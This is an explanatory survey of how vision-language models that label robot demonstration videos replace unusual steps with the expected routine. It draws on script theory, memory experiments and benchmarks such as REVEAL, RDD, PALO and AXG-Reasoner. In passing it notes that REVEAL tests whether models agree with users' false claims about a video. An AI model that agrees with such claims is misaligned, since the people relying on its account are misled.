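There are $2^{99}$ ways to cut a recording of 100 frames, which is too many to try. But the total score is a sum over separate pieces, so the best way to cut the first 60 frames doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The algorithm can therefore build up the answer from shorter stretches, and it needs to score only the 4,950 possible pieces of at least two frames. Gemini 1.5 Flash then names the pieces.

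Yan and colleagues tested RDD on 13 tasks in RLBench, a simulated benchmark. The policy's training data consisted of 1,908 demonstrations, which a hand-written rule had cut into 12,700 segments wherever the gripper opened or closed or the arm stopped. They then trained the planner on three new demonstrations per task, cut in different ways, and measured how often the robot succeeded:

| How the planner's demonstrations were cut | Success rate (%) |
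|---|---|
| The hand-written rule that cut the policy's training data | 75.1 ± 4.7 |
| RDD | 74.9 ± 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to find the boundaries | 72.6 ± 4.7 |
| UVD, which cuts at visual change points | 71.4 ± 5.1 |
| Ten pieces of equal length | 71.3 ± 5.4 |
| No training on the new demonstrations | 52.6 ± 8.2 |

RDD nearly matches the hand-written rule without having to apply it to the new recordings. But the differences between the methods are small compared with the spread of the results. Even cutting the recordings into ten equal pieces, regardless of what the robot is doing, scores within four points of the best method. RDD's advantage is clearer on recordings of a real robot doing a supermarket task. The overlap between its pieces and the reference decomposition averaged 0.706, against 0.506 for UVD, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

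None of this tests whether the pieces match the demonstrator's plan, and matching it isn't RDD's goal. Yan and colleagues describe the objective as using skills that the policy "already possesses". This is the right target for their purpose, because even a perfect description of a person's intention is of little use to a planner if the policy has never learned the corresponding movement.

The two targets differ for the tea-maker. If the policy has practised serving tea but not rinsing cups, the closest match for the rinse is probably a serving. The images before and after pouring look much the same in both cases, first showing a full pot and empty cups, then an emptier pot and full cups. If a piece covers both pouring the tea and emptying the cups, it begins and ends with empty cups, and the tea poured in between affects the score only through the length of the piece.

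A low average score for even RDD's best decomposition is a useful warning that the recording probably contains subtasks the policy hasn't learned. For such cases, Yan and colleagues suggest a different formula, which compares only the last image of each piece and gives some weight to visual change points. On varied household demonstrations, its overlap with the reference was 0.630 at best, compared with 0.598 for UVD. However, a low score means only that the images are unfamiliar to this robot. An ordinary way of making tea would score low if the policy had never made tea, and a highly unusual order of familiar steps could score well.

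Labels can also be chosen to suit a planner. In *Atomic Action Slicing*, Tabakov, Kiyamousavi and colleagues (2025) cut LIBERO demonstrations into 2,124 short actions, each of a fixed type that a planner can use. Training on these actions raised a policy's success on LIBERO's long tasks from 83.8% to 88.8%. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's segments closely match the planner's plans. That agreement helps with planning, but a model could also achieve it by returning the standard plan for every demonstrator.

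### Letting the recorded actions choose a plan

In an earlier method, PALO (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Policy Adaptation via Language Optimization*), GPT-4o receives the instruction and the first image and proposes 15 decompositions. To find the one that best fits five demonstrations of the task, PALO feeds each candidate's subtasks in order to an existing robot policy that follows short instructions, then measures how far the predicted movements are from the recorded ones.

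For a list of subtasks $c = (c_1, \ldots, c_K)$, let $u = (u_1, \ldots, u_K)$ be a division of a demonstration $\tau$ into $K$ consecutive pieces, and let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the robot's situation and recorded movement at time $t$. PALO picks

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} \sum_{\tau} \min_{u} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in u_k} \big\lVert a_t - \pi(s_t, c_k) \big\rVert^2.$$

The search for the best boundaries tries 20,000 random divisions. This is a small sample, because a recording of 200 time steps can be divided into six pieces in about 2.5 billion ways.

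The robot then performs the task by following the winning list. Over eight real-world tasks with ten trials each, it succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the best policy that used no demonstrations. When Myers and colleagues used a single plan from GPT-4o without comparing it with the demonstrations, success averaged 24%. When they kept the comparison but divided the demonstrations into pieces of equal length, it averaged 35%. The demonstrations therefore contained a lot of information missing from the VLM's first proposal, much of it about timing.

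The method only uses the recordings to choose among the 15 candidate plans, though, so it can't add a rinse if none of them includes one. The planning prompt also limits the candidates to a list of permitted skills, such as moving the gripper left or closing it, and requires every subtask to end with a return to a neutral position. The plan would include that return even if the demonstrator went straight from one object to the next.

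The boundaries $u$ can differ between recordings, but the subtask list $c$ is the same for all of them, because Myers and colleagues assume that one sequence of subtasks fits the task. If four people serve the first infusion and one pours it away, PALO finds a single list for all five, which will usually follow the majority.

Even for a single recording, the score measures how well a phrase works as a command for this policy. If the policy has learned "pour tea into the cups" but has never encountered "rinse the cups", it will probably predict the pouring movement better when given the familiar phrase. PALO would then choose that phrase for good practical reasons, even if the demonstrator meant to rinse the cups.

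### What the instruction adds

Many pipelines that begin with the video also give the model the overall instruction. *AtomVLA* does this, but Yan and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro only that a robot is doing a task with several steps. An instruction can clear up ambiguities, such as whether a white object is a mug or a bowl. It also indicates which steps to expect.

A rough calculation shows why this matters most when there are few images, although a VLM doesn't explicitly calculate probabilities this way. Suppose that, given "make tea", a VLM treats serving as 19 times as likely as rinsing whenever tea runs from a pot into cups. Two images of the pour that fit both descriptions equally well leave those odds unchanged, so "serve the tea" has a probability of 95%. If a third image shows the cups being emptied into a tray, and this is 50 times as likely after a rinse as after a serving, the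 odds become 50 to 19 in favour of the rinse, or about 72%. The label then depends on a single image, which sampling one image per second may miss.

*Keypose Exploration* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL-235B to describe one demonstration of each task, including events such as grasping, contact and release. Software then corrects the timing of these events by matching them to the arm's movements and the gripper's opening and closing. To save computation, the pipeline applies the same sequence of events to the other demonstrations of the task without running the VLM on them.

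This works for the tasks that Lu and colleagues studied, such as picking up a can and putting it in a fixed place, where every recording has much the same events. With tea-making, the result would depend on whose recording the model described. The pipeline would look for a rinse in every recording if that person rinsed the leaves, and otherwise in none.

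## What counts as imposing a generic plan

A labeller who knows how people usually make tea needs much less evidence to follow a video of someone making it. In their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson called this kind of knowledge a script, meaning a stored account of how an everyday activity normally goes. They wrote that people use scripts to fill in what a story leaves out.

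Their best-known example is eating at a restaurant. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) reproduces an adapted version of this script. It lists props (such as a menu), roles (such as a waiter), the conditions for starting (a hungry customer with money), the results, and 24 actions in four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Someone who reads that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left can use the script to infer that John ate.

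A labeller's generic plan is a script in this sense. The terms clash slightly, because Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, used "plan" for the general knowledge that people fall back on in unfamiliar situations. They needed both scripts and plans because, as they point out in *Plans*, a chapter of the 1977 book, nobody could write a script for every possible story.

In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank describes a script as a chain of events that can branch and then rejoin at a few defining points, which for a restaurant are eating and paying. A diner may order from a waiter or pick up food at a counter. A tea script could likewise have a branch with a rinse. The mistake is to take the usual branch despite evidence for another, or without looking for such evidence.

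An early program called SAM shows how easily a system can impose a generic plan. Cullingford (1975), in *An Approach to the Organization of Mundane World Knowledge*, gave it a story in which John goes to a restaurant, sits down, gets mad and leaves. In SAM's longer retelling, John is upset because no waiter came to the table. This is a sensible guess, but the story doesn't mention a waiter, and John might have been angry about the prices. In another story, John orders a lobster, leaves a large tip and goes. When asked whether John paid the bill, SAM answered that he did, though the story doesn't say so.

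SAM could also mark an inference as uncertain. In an example from the lecture slides *Understanding Connected Text*, someone asks whether John sat down, which the story never states, and the program answers "Probably". A subtask label doesn't express that uncertainty, so a planner trained on it can't distinguish what the labeller saw from what the labeller assumed.

### When filling in becomes imposing

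A label is imposed if it comes from the generic plan and the video does not support it. Many labels match the generic plan because the demonstrator followed it, and these are correct. Many others are wrong for reasons unrelated to any plan, such as calling the kettle a jug. Calling the rinse "serve the tea" is imposed because it replaces an unusual step with a usual one.

Support for a label has to be judged against the whole recording. A single image of a pot tilted over some cups is compatible with serving, but a video in which the demonstrator then empties the cups into a tray is not. If the model received only the first image, "serving" was a reasonable answer, but the label still counts as imposed because that classification depends on the label and where it came from, not on whether the model reasoned badly.

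A label can also describe something that happened but isn't in the video. If the recording opens with a steaming kettle, somebody must have boiled the water. But "boil the water" is still wrong as a subtask, because no part of the video shows it.

It is often impossible to tell from one recording whether a label came from the video or from a generic plan, but comparing two recordings makes it easier. If a model gives the same list of subtasks, with no rinse, for a tea-maker who rinses and one who doesn't, it did not respond to the difference between them. The list is correct for the person who didn't rinse, but it would have been the same if that person had rinsed.

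### Five kinds of displacement

A generic plan can displace a particular one in at least five ways. The examples below are invented, and they don't all come from the same tea-maker:

| Kind | What the demonstrator does | What the decomposition contains |
|---|---|---|
| A step inserted | Leaves the lid off the pot | "Put the lid on the pot" |
| A step omitted | Rinses the leaves, then brews | Filling the pot, brewing and serving, with no rinse |
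| An order normalised | Pours in the water, then adds the leaves | "Add the leaves", then "pour in the water" |
| An action renamed | Pours the first infusion over the cups to warm them | "Serve the tea" |
| A granularity forced | Makes three short infusions, serving each one | A single subtask, "brew and serve the tea" |

People add steps when they remember stories. Bower and colleagues had 18 students read short texts about routines such as visiting a doctor or making tea, each containing about eight of the 20 or so actions in the script for that routine. After spending 20 minutes on another task, the students wrote down what they remembered. Actions that the script implied but the text never stated made up 19% of what they recalled when they had read one story based on a script, 31% when they had read two, and 28% when they had read three. The comparison with a VLM is loose because the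 students worked from memory and a VLM has the frames available, but a VLM still has to infer what happened between frames.

Some prompts encourage omissions. *BagelVLA* (2026) uses a labelling prompt that specifies the "key steps" the task requires. Tea can be made without a rinse, so a model that follows this wording closely may leave the rinse out. *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses a language model, Gemma-2 9B, to plan from the instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. The prompt includes a warning not to invent subtasks that the instruction doesn't explicitly require, such as opening a drawer. This is a good safeguard against inserted steps, but it makes omissions more likely. If the demonstrator did open a drawer, the plan may have no step for it, and the prompt that later matches the plan to the robot's movements permits only subtasks in the plan.

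Every subtask in a decomposition has a start and an end time, so putting subtasks in the wrong order mislabels the video. If a labeller writes "add the leaves" before "pour in the water" for someone who did the reverse, each stretch of video gets the other's name. A reviewer who watches the video alongside the labels should notice this error, which would be invisible in a list without times.

Bower and colleagues also measured how far remembered events drift back towards their usual order. Twelve students studied routines on sets of 12 cards, with four cards in the wrong places, and later tried to rebuild each sequence. The misplaced actions moved about 48% of the way back to their normal positions. In an earlier attempt, the researchers had shuffled all 12 cards and found no such drift, because the students remembered that everything had been mixed up. If VLMs behave similarly, they are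 more likely to impose a generic plan on a demonstration that is normal except for one detail than on one that is strange throughout.

Renaming is hard to avoid when the labeller has a closed list of names. In *ActMem*, the labelling pipeline discards any name that isn't on its list, so it keeps "rinse the cups" only if somebody included it. A list can be quite specific, though. One benchmark in the same paper has a subtask called "pour the tomato sauce over the cookies first time", which separates the first pour from later ones. A similar entry for tea would separate the rinse from the serving, but the list's writer would have to expect two pours.

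Forced granularity is the hardest of the five to call an imposition because a coarse label can still be accurate: "Brew and serve the tea" is true of someone who makes three infusions. Forced granularity becomes a problem when the required size of a subtask removes a difference between demonstrators. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) requires exactly one subtask for each selected image, so nine images produce nine subtasks, whether the person did five things or fifteen. The annotation prompt in *Robobench* (2025) allows one verb per step unless two actions happen at the same time, while *AtomVLA* specifies "coarse-grained" subtasks.

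People sometimes remember unusual events better than routine ones. In a further experiment, Bower and colleagues added interruptions to their stories, such as a menu in a language the diner can't read, along with irrelevant details, such as the print on the menu. Students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the script's own actions and 32% of the irrelevant details. A VLM might therefore label a spilled cup of tea, which gets in the way of the goal, but leave out a rinse, which interrupts nothing and may look irrelevant to someone who doesn't know the custom. This is a guess about VLMs based on students' memories, but anyone with a set of labelled videos could test it.

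### A reasonable labeller that is always wrong about the same people

A labeller can impose a generic plan even when its reasoning is correct, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose nine in ten tea-makers follow the generic plan and one in ten follows a particular plan that includes a rinse. Before the labeller processes the video, its probabilities are 0.9 for the generic plan and 0.1 for the particular plan.

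The demonstrator in this video does rinse. Many frames fit both plans equally well and can be ignored. Each of the others, the informative frames, is three times as likely under the particular plan as under the generic one. If these frames are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the particular plan after $n$ of them as

$$P(\text{particular} \mid n) = \frac{0.1 \times 3^n}{0.1 \times 3^n + 0.9} = \frac{3^n}{3^n + 9}.$$

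| Informative frames | Probability of the particular plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.90 |

A labeller that returns the likelier plan will therefore return "generic" after one informative frame, which is wrong for this demonstrator. Two frames produce a tie, and it takes three to get the correct label. After one frame there is a 25% chance of a rinse, but the label doesn't show this because the labeller has to return one plan or the other.

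Suppose a labeller answers "generic" for all 100 demonstrators. It is right about 90 and wrong about the ten who rinse, so its accuracy is 90%. A second labeller uses the video and finds five of the ten rinses, but wrongly adds a rinse for nine of the 90 ordinary tea-makers. It gets 81 plus five right, for an accuracy of 86%. The labeller that ignores the video therefore has the higher average accuracy, even though it scores 0% on the people who rinse and the second labeller scores 50%.

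Scoring frame by frame makes the problem even harder to see. If each recording lasts four minutes, the rinse takes 20 seconds and the first labeller gets everything else right, 99.2% of all frames have the correct label. A planner trained on those labels would still learn that nobody rinses. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* that the expected answer usually matches the visible one in ordinary videos, so a good score doesn't show which of them a model used.

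### The argument and the objections to it

The case for expecting imposed labels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A labeller returns the description that is likeliest given the frames, the instruction and its training.
2. The training material mostly describes tasks in their usual form.
3. The sampled frames often fit both a usual description and an unusual one.
4. So when a demonstrator does something unusual, the labeller will often replace it with what people usually do.

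The conclusion follows because, when the frames are ambiguous, the model's training leads it to give the usual description. But "mostly" and "often" are vague, and most of the disagreement is about how much they cover.

One objection to the opening premise is that a prompt changes what the model is supposed to produce. *ARC* (2026) prompts the model to preserve small physical details, including dragging, failed attempts and corrections, and not to compress the video into a "generic task script". Given such a prompt, the model doesn't have to choose between "rinse the cups" and "serve the tea". It can write "pour liquid from the pot over the cups", which is true in either case.

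This instruction addresses insertion and renaming well, but the cautious description leaves out the demonstrator's purpose. It also can't recover a rinse that happens between two sampled frames. The prompt's wording isn't evidence that models follow the instruction when they have strong priors, so this has to be tested. Other prompts give the opposite guidance, such as the one in *AtomVLA*, which tells the model to use the overall goal to interpret the robot's actions correctly.

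The objection to the premise about training is that the web is full of variation. Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *MERLOT*, trained a model on six million YouTube videos so that it would acquire what they call script knowledge. They deliberately mixed instructional videos with everyday vlogs and other material, and found that training on instructional videos alone made the model worse. (Part of the training was to put scrambled frames back in order, which rewards a model for knowing how things usually go.)

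People also like to write about exceptions. When Bower and colleagues asked students for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, many wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. The researchers then asked for a list of what people generally do, and the answers became very uniform. Of the 730 restaurant actions that 33 students listed, only four appeared on just one student's list. Asking a VLM for the steps of a task resembles asking for such a list, so the VLM may give the standard version even if its training data contain many odd ones.

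How much the data vary is an empirical question, but variation alone doesn't defeat the argument. If one in ten tea videos includes a rinse, a model that has learned this rate perfectly will start with a probability of 0.1, the figure used in the calculation above. Variation helps more when visible clues accompany it. Suppose small clay pots and draining trays are ten times as common among people who rinse. A model that sees them should raise the probability of a rinse from 0.1 to about 0.53 before anyone has poured anything. That helps demonstrators who rinse, but the model may now insert a rinse when someone with a clay pot skips it.

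One objection to the premise about sampling is that more frames and better models would fix the problem. *ActMem*'s pipeline gives the VLM at most 12 frames per recording. If these are evenly spaced over two minutes, there is a 50% chance that none of them shows a five-second rinse. Denser sampling would solve this. In the calculation, three informative frames were enough to reverse the answer, and with enough independent evidence a labeller can overcome any expectation short of certainty.

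But neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so ten images of the same tilted pot provide little more information than one. A model may also underweight the images. If it treated each informative frame as favouring the rinse by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, it would need six of them to prefer the right plan. Sethuraman and colleagues report that some video models register visual evidence internally but then answer according to prior expectations. Researchers therefore have to measure how much denser sampling helps each model.

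Even if this argument is correct, it may rarely matter, because most robot demonstrations are standardised. An operator who picks up the same can 50 times has little room to vary the task, so the generic plan is often the true one. If 99 in 100 demonstrators follow it, a labeller that always returns it is wrong only 1% of the time. But the remaining demonstrator is worse off than before, because it now takes five informative frames to outweigh the labeller's prior.

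A standardised procedure can also be unusual. If a laboratory trains its operators to wipe the gripper before every grasp, a plan based on what people usually do would omit that step from every recording. A group can check whether this objection holds for its own data by watching a random sample of recordings and counting departures from the expected steps. The count would probably be low for a robot arm that sorts blocks, but it could be much higher for Wu and colleagues' first-person recordings if the people in them were doing the tasks in their own way.

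## Experiments in which the video departs from the expected order

Several groups have tested models on videos whose visible steps differ from the expected ones, so that a model's answer shows which it relied on. The broadest of these tests is REVEAL, a benchmark by Sethuraman and colleagues that covers 12 video models. One part tests whether models agree with a user's false claims about a video, but the parts closest to subtask labelling reorder a video's steps or remove one.

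### Shuffled, blank and unrelated cooking videos

The order test uses YouCook2, a collection of cooking videos in which annotators marked where each step starts and ends. Software cuts a video at those marks and joins the pieces in a different order. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about the first action, the last action or the whole sequence.

In an example from the paper, a cook cuts vegetables, boils water, adds seasoning and serves. The shuffled version shows serving, then cutting, seasoning and boiling. The correct answer to "what is the last action?" is now "boil water", but a model that relies on how cooking usually goes will choose "serve". Sethuraman and colleagues call "serve" the canonical answer, meaning the one that was correct before the shuffle. The other two options are distractors.

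The researchers also pair the same questions with ten seconds of black frames, or with an unrelated clip from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of daily life. In both cases one of the options is that the video doesn't show the answer, and this is the correct choice. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the share of errors that were canonical answers in the last column:

| | Reordered | Blank | Unrelated | Canonical share of errors |
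|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.9 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 27.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4 | 15.6 | 23.0 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17.2 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 62.9 |

On reordered videos, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scores above 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Most of the other models score clearly below it. Poor visual perception alone can't explain this, because random guessing would score higher. Something must be biasing these models toward a particular wrong answer.

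The last column indicates what it is. Sethuraman and colleagues call this measure the cumulative language prior, or CLP. With $E$ for the set of questions a model gets wrong, $\hat{y}_i$ for its answer to question $i$ and $y_i^{LP}$ for the canonical answer,

$$\text{CLP} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{LP}\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If a model's errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, its CLP would be about 33%. The models' figures are between 56% and 70%.

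CLP is hard to interpret without accuracy because it covers only the questions a model gets wrong. A model that gets two questions out of 100 wrong, giving the canonical answer both times, has a CLP of 100%. A model that gets all 100 wrong and gives the canonical answer to 50 of them has a CLP of only 50%, although it gives that answer 25 times as often. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B have almost the same CLP. But if the three kinds of video had equal numbers of questions, Gemini would have given the canonical answer to about 34% of all questions and Qwen to about 58%.

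Gemini is the best model on reordered videos but the worst on blank ones, where its accuracy falls to 1.0% with 45 seconds of black frames. A model can therefore be fairly good at following a visible sequence and still almost never report that the video lacks the information it needs. Using such a model to label demonstrations is risky when the demonstrator's back blocks the camera, since it may fill the gap with the step that usually comes next.

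Shuffled videos have some features that unusual demonstrations lack. A clip of someone serving food shows a finished dish, which suggests that the clip belongs at the end, so a model could choose "serve" from the images while ignoring the clip's position. This can't explain why around 70% of the errors on blank videos are canonical answers. The shuffled order is also often impossible, such as serving a meal before cooking it, whereas rinsing tea leaves is only uncommon. The students in Bower and colleagues' study drifted towards the usual order when a few cards were out of place, but not when all of them were. If models behave similarly, tests with completely shuffled videos may underestimate how often they overlook a single odd step.

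All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages aren't estimates for the newer models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, that now label robot data. They are more relevant to existing labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote TREAD's plans and matched them to the videos. Sethuraman and colleagues also list first-person robotics among the areas they haven't tested. A video of a gripper moving blocks gives a model fewer familiar routines to rely on than a cooking video does, but its images are probably less familiar too.

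### Order learned from a dataset

Systems without a language model can also learn to rely on a fixed order of actions. Kim, Zhang and Jung (2025), in *Exploring Ordinal Bias in Action Recognition for Instructional Videos*, studied specialised networks that assign an action to every frame of a video. Such a network learns from one collection of labelled videos, and these collections are repetitive. In GTEA, which has 28 short kitchen videos, the action after "close" is "put" about 95% of the time. The researchers call a network's reliance on such patterns "ordinal bias".

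Researchers shuffled the steps in the test videos and measured how well a network called ASFormer recovered the new sequence. The edit score is 100 for a perfect sequence and falls with every action the network inserts, omits or gets wrong. It dropped from 84.0 to 50.7 on the GTEA dataset and from 73.5 to 37.2 on 50Salads, a set of 50 videos of people making salad.

In another test, Kim and colleagues blanked out the frames of an action that nearly always follows another, such as "put" after "close". The correct label for these frames was "no action", but the networks often predicted an action. The researchers acknowledge that the networks had not trained on such frames, so some of these errors may come from the unfamiliar input.

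A milder version of the shuffle replaces only the second action of a common pair with an action from elsewhere in the video, which is closer to a demonstration with one odd step. The share of frames that ASFormer labelled correctly fell from 80.0% to 71.9% on GTEA and from 85.6% to 70.1% on 50Salads. It fell by only two percentage points on Breakfast, a collection of more than 1,700 videos, but the pair chosen there starts with an action that makes up 1.6% of the data, so the change affected few frames.

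Kim and colleagues also tried adding masked and shuffled videos to the training data. ASFormer's accuracy on the original GTEA videos then fell from 80.0% to 76.9%, and they conclude that extra data doesn't remove the bias. This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the usual order is useful information about ordinary videos, and a network that had stopped relying on it would probably lose some accuracy on them.

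The finding points to a risk for groups that train their own labelling models. If the training labels come from one laboratory where operators always open the drawer before picking up the cup, the model can learn that order along with what the two actions look like. It may then label the actions in that order even when an operator elsewhere picks up the cup first.

### Describing a video with a step missing

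To test whether models add steps that a video doesn't show, Sethuraman and colleagues cut a meaningful action out of each of 100 Ego4D clips and presented the result as a complete video. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the correct sequence of actions from four options. In the free version, it is told to write one sentence about what is visible, without inferring, completing or guessing any missing steps. GPT-4o-mini then compares the sentence with a correct description of the visible actions and marks it wrong if it contains anything extra.

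The first two columns of the table give the results in percent. The last is a calculation from them, explained below.

| | Multiple choice | Free summary | Multiple choice, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 82 | 78 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 38 | 60 |
| GPT-5-nano | 64 | 32 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32 | 18 | 9 |
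| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 30 | 17 | 7 |

Writing a free summary is closer to subtask labelling than choosing from given options, since a labeller usually writes its own descriptions. Models also score lower on the free summary. With given options, a model only has to find the sequence that best fits the video, but in a summary it also has to leave out natural-sounding continuations that the video doesn't show. For example, "and pours the water" is a natural continuation of "picks up the kettle", and a single addition like this fails the whole summary.

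Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a guess is right a quarter of the time in multiple choice and almost never in free text. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four options, the share it really knows is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 25}{75}.$$

With this correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano still score about 20 points lower when they write freely than in multiple choice, while humans do equally well in both formats. For the other four models, the difference disappears or reverses, but they score so close to chance in multiple choice that the test can't show whether writing is harder for them.

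The judge fails sentences that infer a cause, an intention or an outcome, as well as those that describe the removed action, so the share of Gemini's summaries that describe that action could be well below 62%. The same judge failed 22% of the human summaries. With 100 clips, the margin of error on Gemini's 38% pass rate is about ten points either way, which is too large to rank Gemini reliably above GPT-5-nano but much smaller than the gap between Gemini and the humans.

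The result is also relevant to labelling prompts such as the one in *ARC*, which instructs the model not to compress the video into a generic script. Gemini was explicitly told not to fill in missing steps, but most of its summaries still added something by this strict standard.

Another REVEAL test measures whether models notice that someone has tampered with a video. Gemini detected 91.3% of spatial changes, such as a bus pasted into a kitchen, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames or a cut of eight to ten seconds. Humans detected 93% of the spatial changes and 97% of the temporal ones. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 56.2% of spatial changes, compared with 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but both detected only about 3% of temporal changes.

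### Answering without the video

A simpler check is to withhold the video and measure how much worse the answers get. Guo and Kong did this with models from 2026 in *Benchmarking and Learning Object-Centric Procedural Understanding in Instructional Videos*. Their benchmark, PROCOBJECT-10K, has 10,522 questions about how objects change during cooking, assembly and other tasks. One question is how a tuna mixture changes between being mixed in a bowl and the end of the video. They had already removed about 30% of the initial questions because a language model could answer them well from the text alone.

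Three language models then graded the answers from 0 to 5. The questions about short moments are those that depend on a brief but critical part of a longer video:

| | All questions, no video | All questions, with video | Short moments, no video | Short moments, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.14 | 3.42 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.34 | 3.64 | 3.08 | 3.30 |

The video raised both models' overall scores by about 0.3 points. On questions about short moments, it made practically no difference to GPT-5.4-Mini's score. A five-second rinse in a four-minute recording would be one such moment.

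Guo and Kong also asked the models to give the start and end times of the evidence for their answers. They scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and correct intervals by the total time they cover. If a rinse lasts from second 60 to second 80 and the model predicts 70 to 90, the overlap is 10 seconds out of 30, for a score of 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 42.0% and GPT-5.4-Mini 40.7%. Models could therefore give a plausible answer without locating the part of the video that supports it.

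Guo and Kong take these results as a sign that models rely on language and common sense instead of the video. The text-only scores support only the narrower claim that the answers are easy to predict. Most of the videos show tasks going roughly as expected, so a model that used the video would often give the same answers as one that ignored it. The questions also name the objects and sometimes the steps. A language model, Qwen3.5, drafted the questions and reference answers before students checked them, so some of the text-only models' success may come from writing the way Qwen does.

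### People who make mistakes

Recordings of people making mistakes avoid the problems of edited video, because the unexpected step really happened and the images before and after it are consistent. In the CVPR paper *AXG-Reasoner*, Lee and Elhamifar tested whether VLMs notice such mistakes. One of their datasets, EgoPER, has 386 first-person recordings of five kitchen tasks, including making tea.

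In one example, the prompt to Qwen2.5-VL-32B gives the goal of making tea, the steps completed so far and the current step, "stir using spoon". The person is stirring with a knife, but the model describes the person as holding a spoon and scores the action 0.8 out of 1 for correctness. In another example, the person drops a tea bag on the floor and takes a new one. The score is again 0.8, and the only problem listed in the model's output is that the images don't show the bag fully submerged.

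The word "spoon" is a clear example of an imposed label, since it comes from the prompt and the images contradict it. It also shows that naming the expected step can affect a model even when the model has the relevant frames.

To measure this more widely, Lee and Elhamifar gave the models segments that people had already cut correctly, so bad boundaries couldn't cause errors. They report F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. With simple prompting, Qwen2.5-VL scored 87.1 at recognising normal segments and 26.3 at recognising mistakes. InternVL3.5, another VLM, scored 88.2 and 13.7. As with the imaginary labeller that never finds a rinse, good performance on ordinary segments is little evidence of good performance on unusual ones.

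Their own method, AXG-Reasoner, raises the scores on mistakes by giving part of the work to other software:

1. It learns from recordings without mistakes which small actions make up each step, and stores the usual sequences as a graph.
2. It aligns a new recording with the graph, and treats any piece that matches nothing as a mistake.
3. For pieces that do match, a VLM judges whether the person did the action correctly. For the others, the prompt states that the person has made a mistake and asks what it was.

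This method raised the F1 for mistakes to 47.0 for Qwen and 44.1 for InternVL, but lowered the scores for normal segments to about 80. On a second dataset, CaptainCook4D, the drop for normal segments was much larger. Qwen's score for mistakes rose from 29.9 to 65.5, but its score for normal segments fell from 53.0 to 24.7 because the method flagged many correct actions as mistakes.

Once the prompt stated that there was a mistake, Qwen correctly described the knife. The images therefore contained enough information for a correct description, and the prompt's wording affected whether Qwen used it. The same wording could also lead a model to invent a mistake in a correct action.

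A rinse would probably fail to match a graph built from videos of people who don't rinse, and AXG-Reasoner would then label it an error. The label would be wrong, but it would still help identify where the recording departs from the usual sequence. A labelling pipeline could send such parts to a person, or have the VLM describe them without the list of expected steps.

### Evidence that is missing and evidence that is overridden

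A model can give the expected answer because its vision encoder missed the relevant detail, or because its language model answered from its priors even though the encoder had captured that detail.

Sethuraman and colleagues separated these cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a model's internal numbers. With $x$ for those numbers at some point in the model, it calculates

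$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top x + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe can predict the fact on new videos, the information must be present at that point.

The fact in this case was whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. The researchers used 1,300 clips of events with a clear direction, such as pouring or melting, together with a reversed copy of each. They kept 400 of the 2,600 videos for testing. Chance is 50%:

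| Where the probe reads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1 |
| Projector, between the encoder and the language model | 71.3 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2 |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9 |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4 |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0 |

A probe can recover the direction of time, such as whether the water is going into the cup or out of it, from the encoder and the early layers of the language model. Its accuracy drops to about chance by the layers where the model forms its answer. With 400 test videos, neither of the last two accuracies is clearly different from 50%.

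Camera movement gave a different pattern. With four possible movements and a chance level of 25%, a probe reached only 39.3% accuracy at the encoder and between 32% and 37% in the language model. The information was already weak at the encoder, so the later layers could lose little of it.

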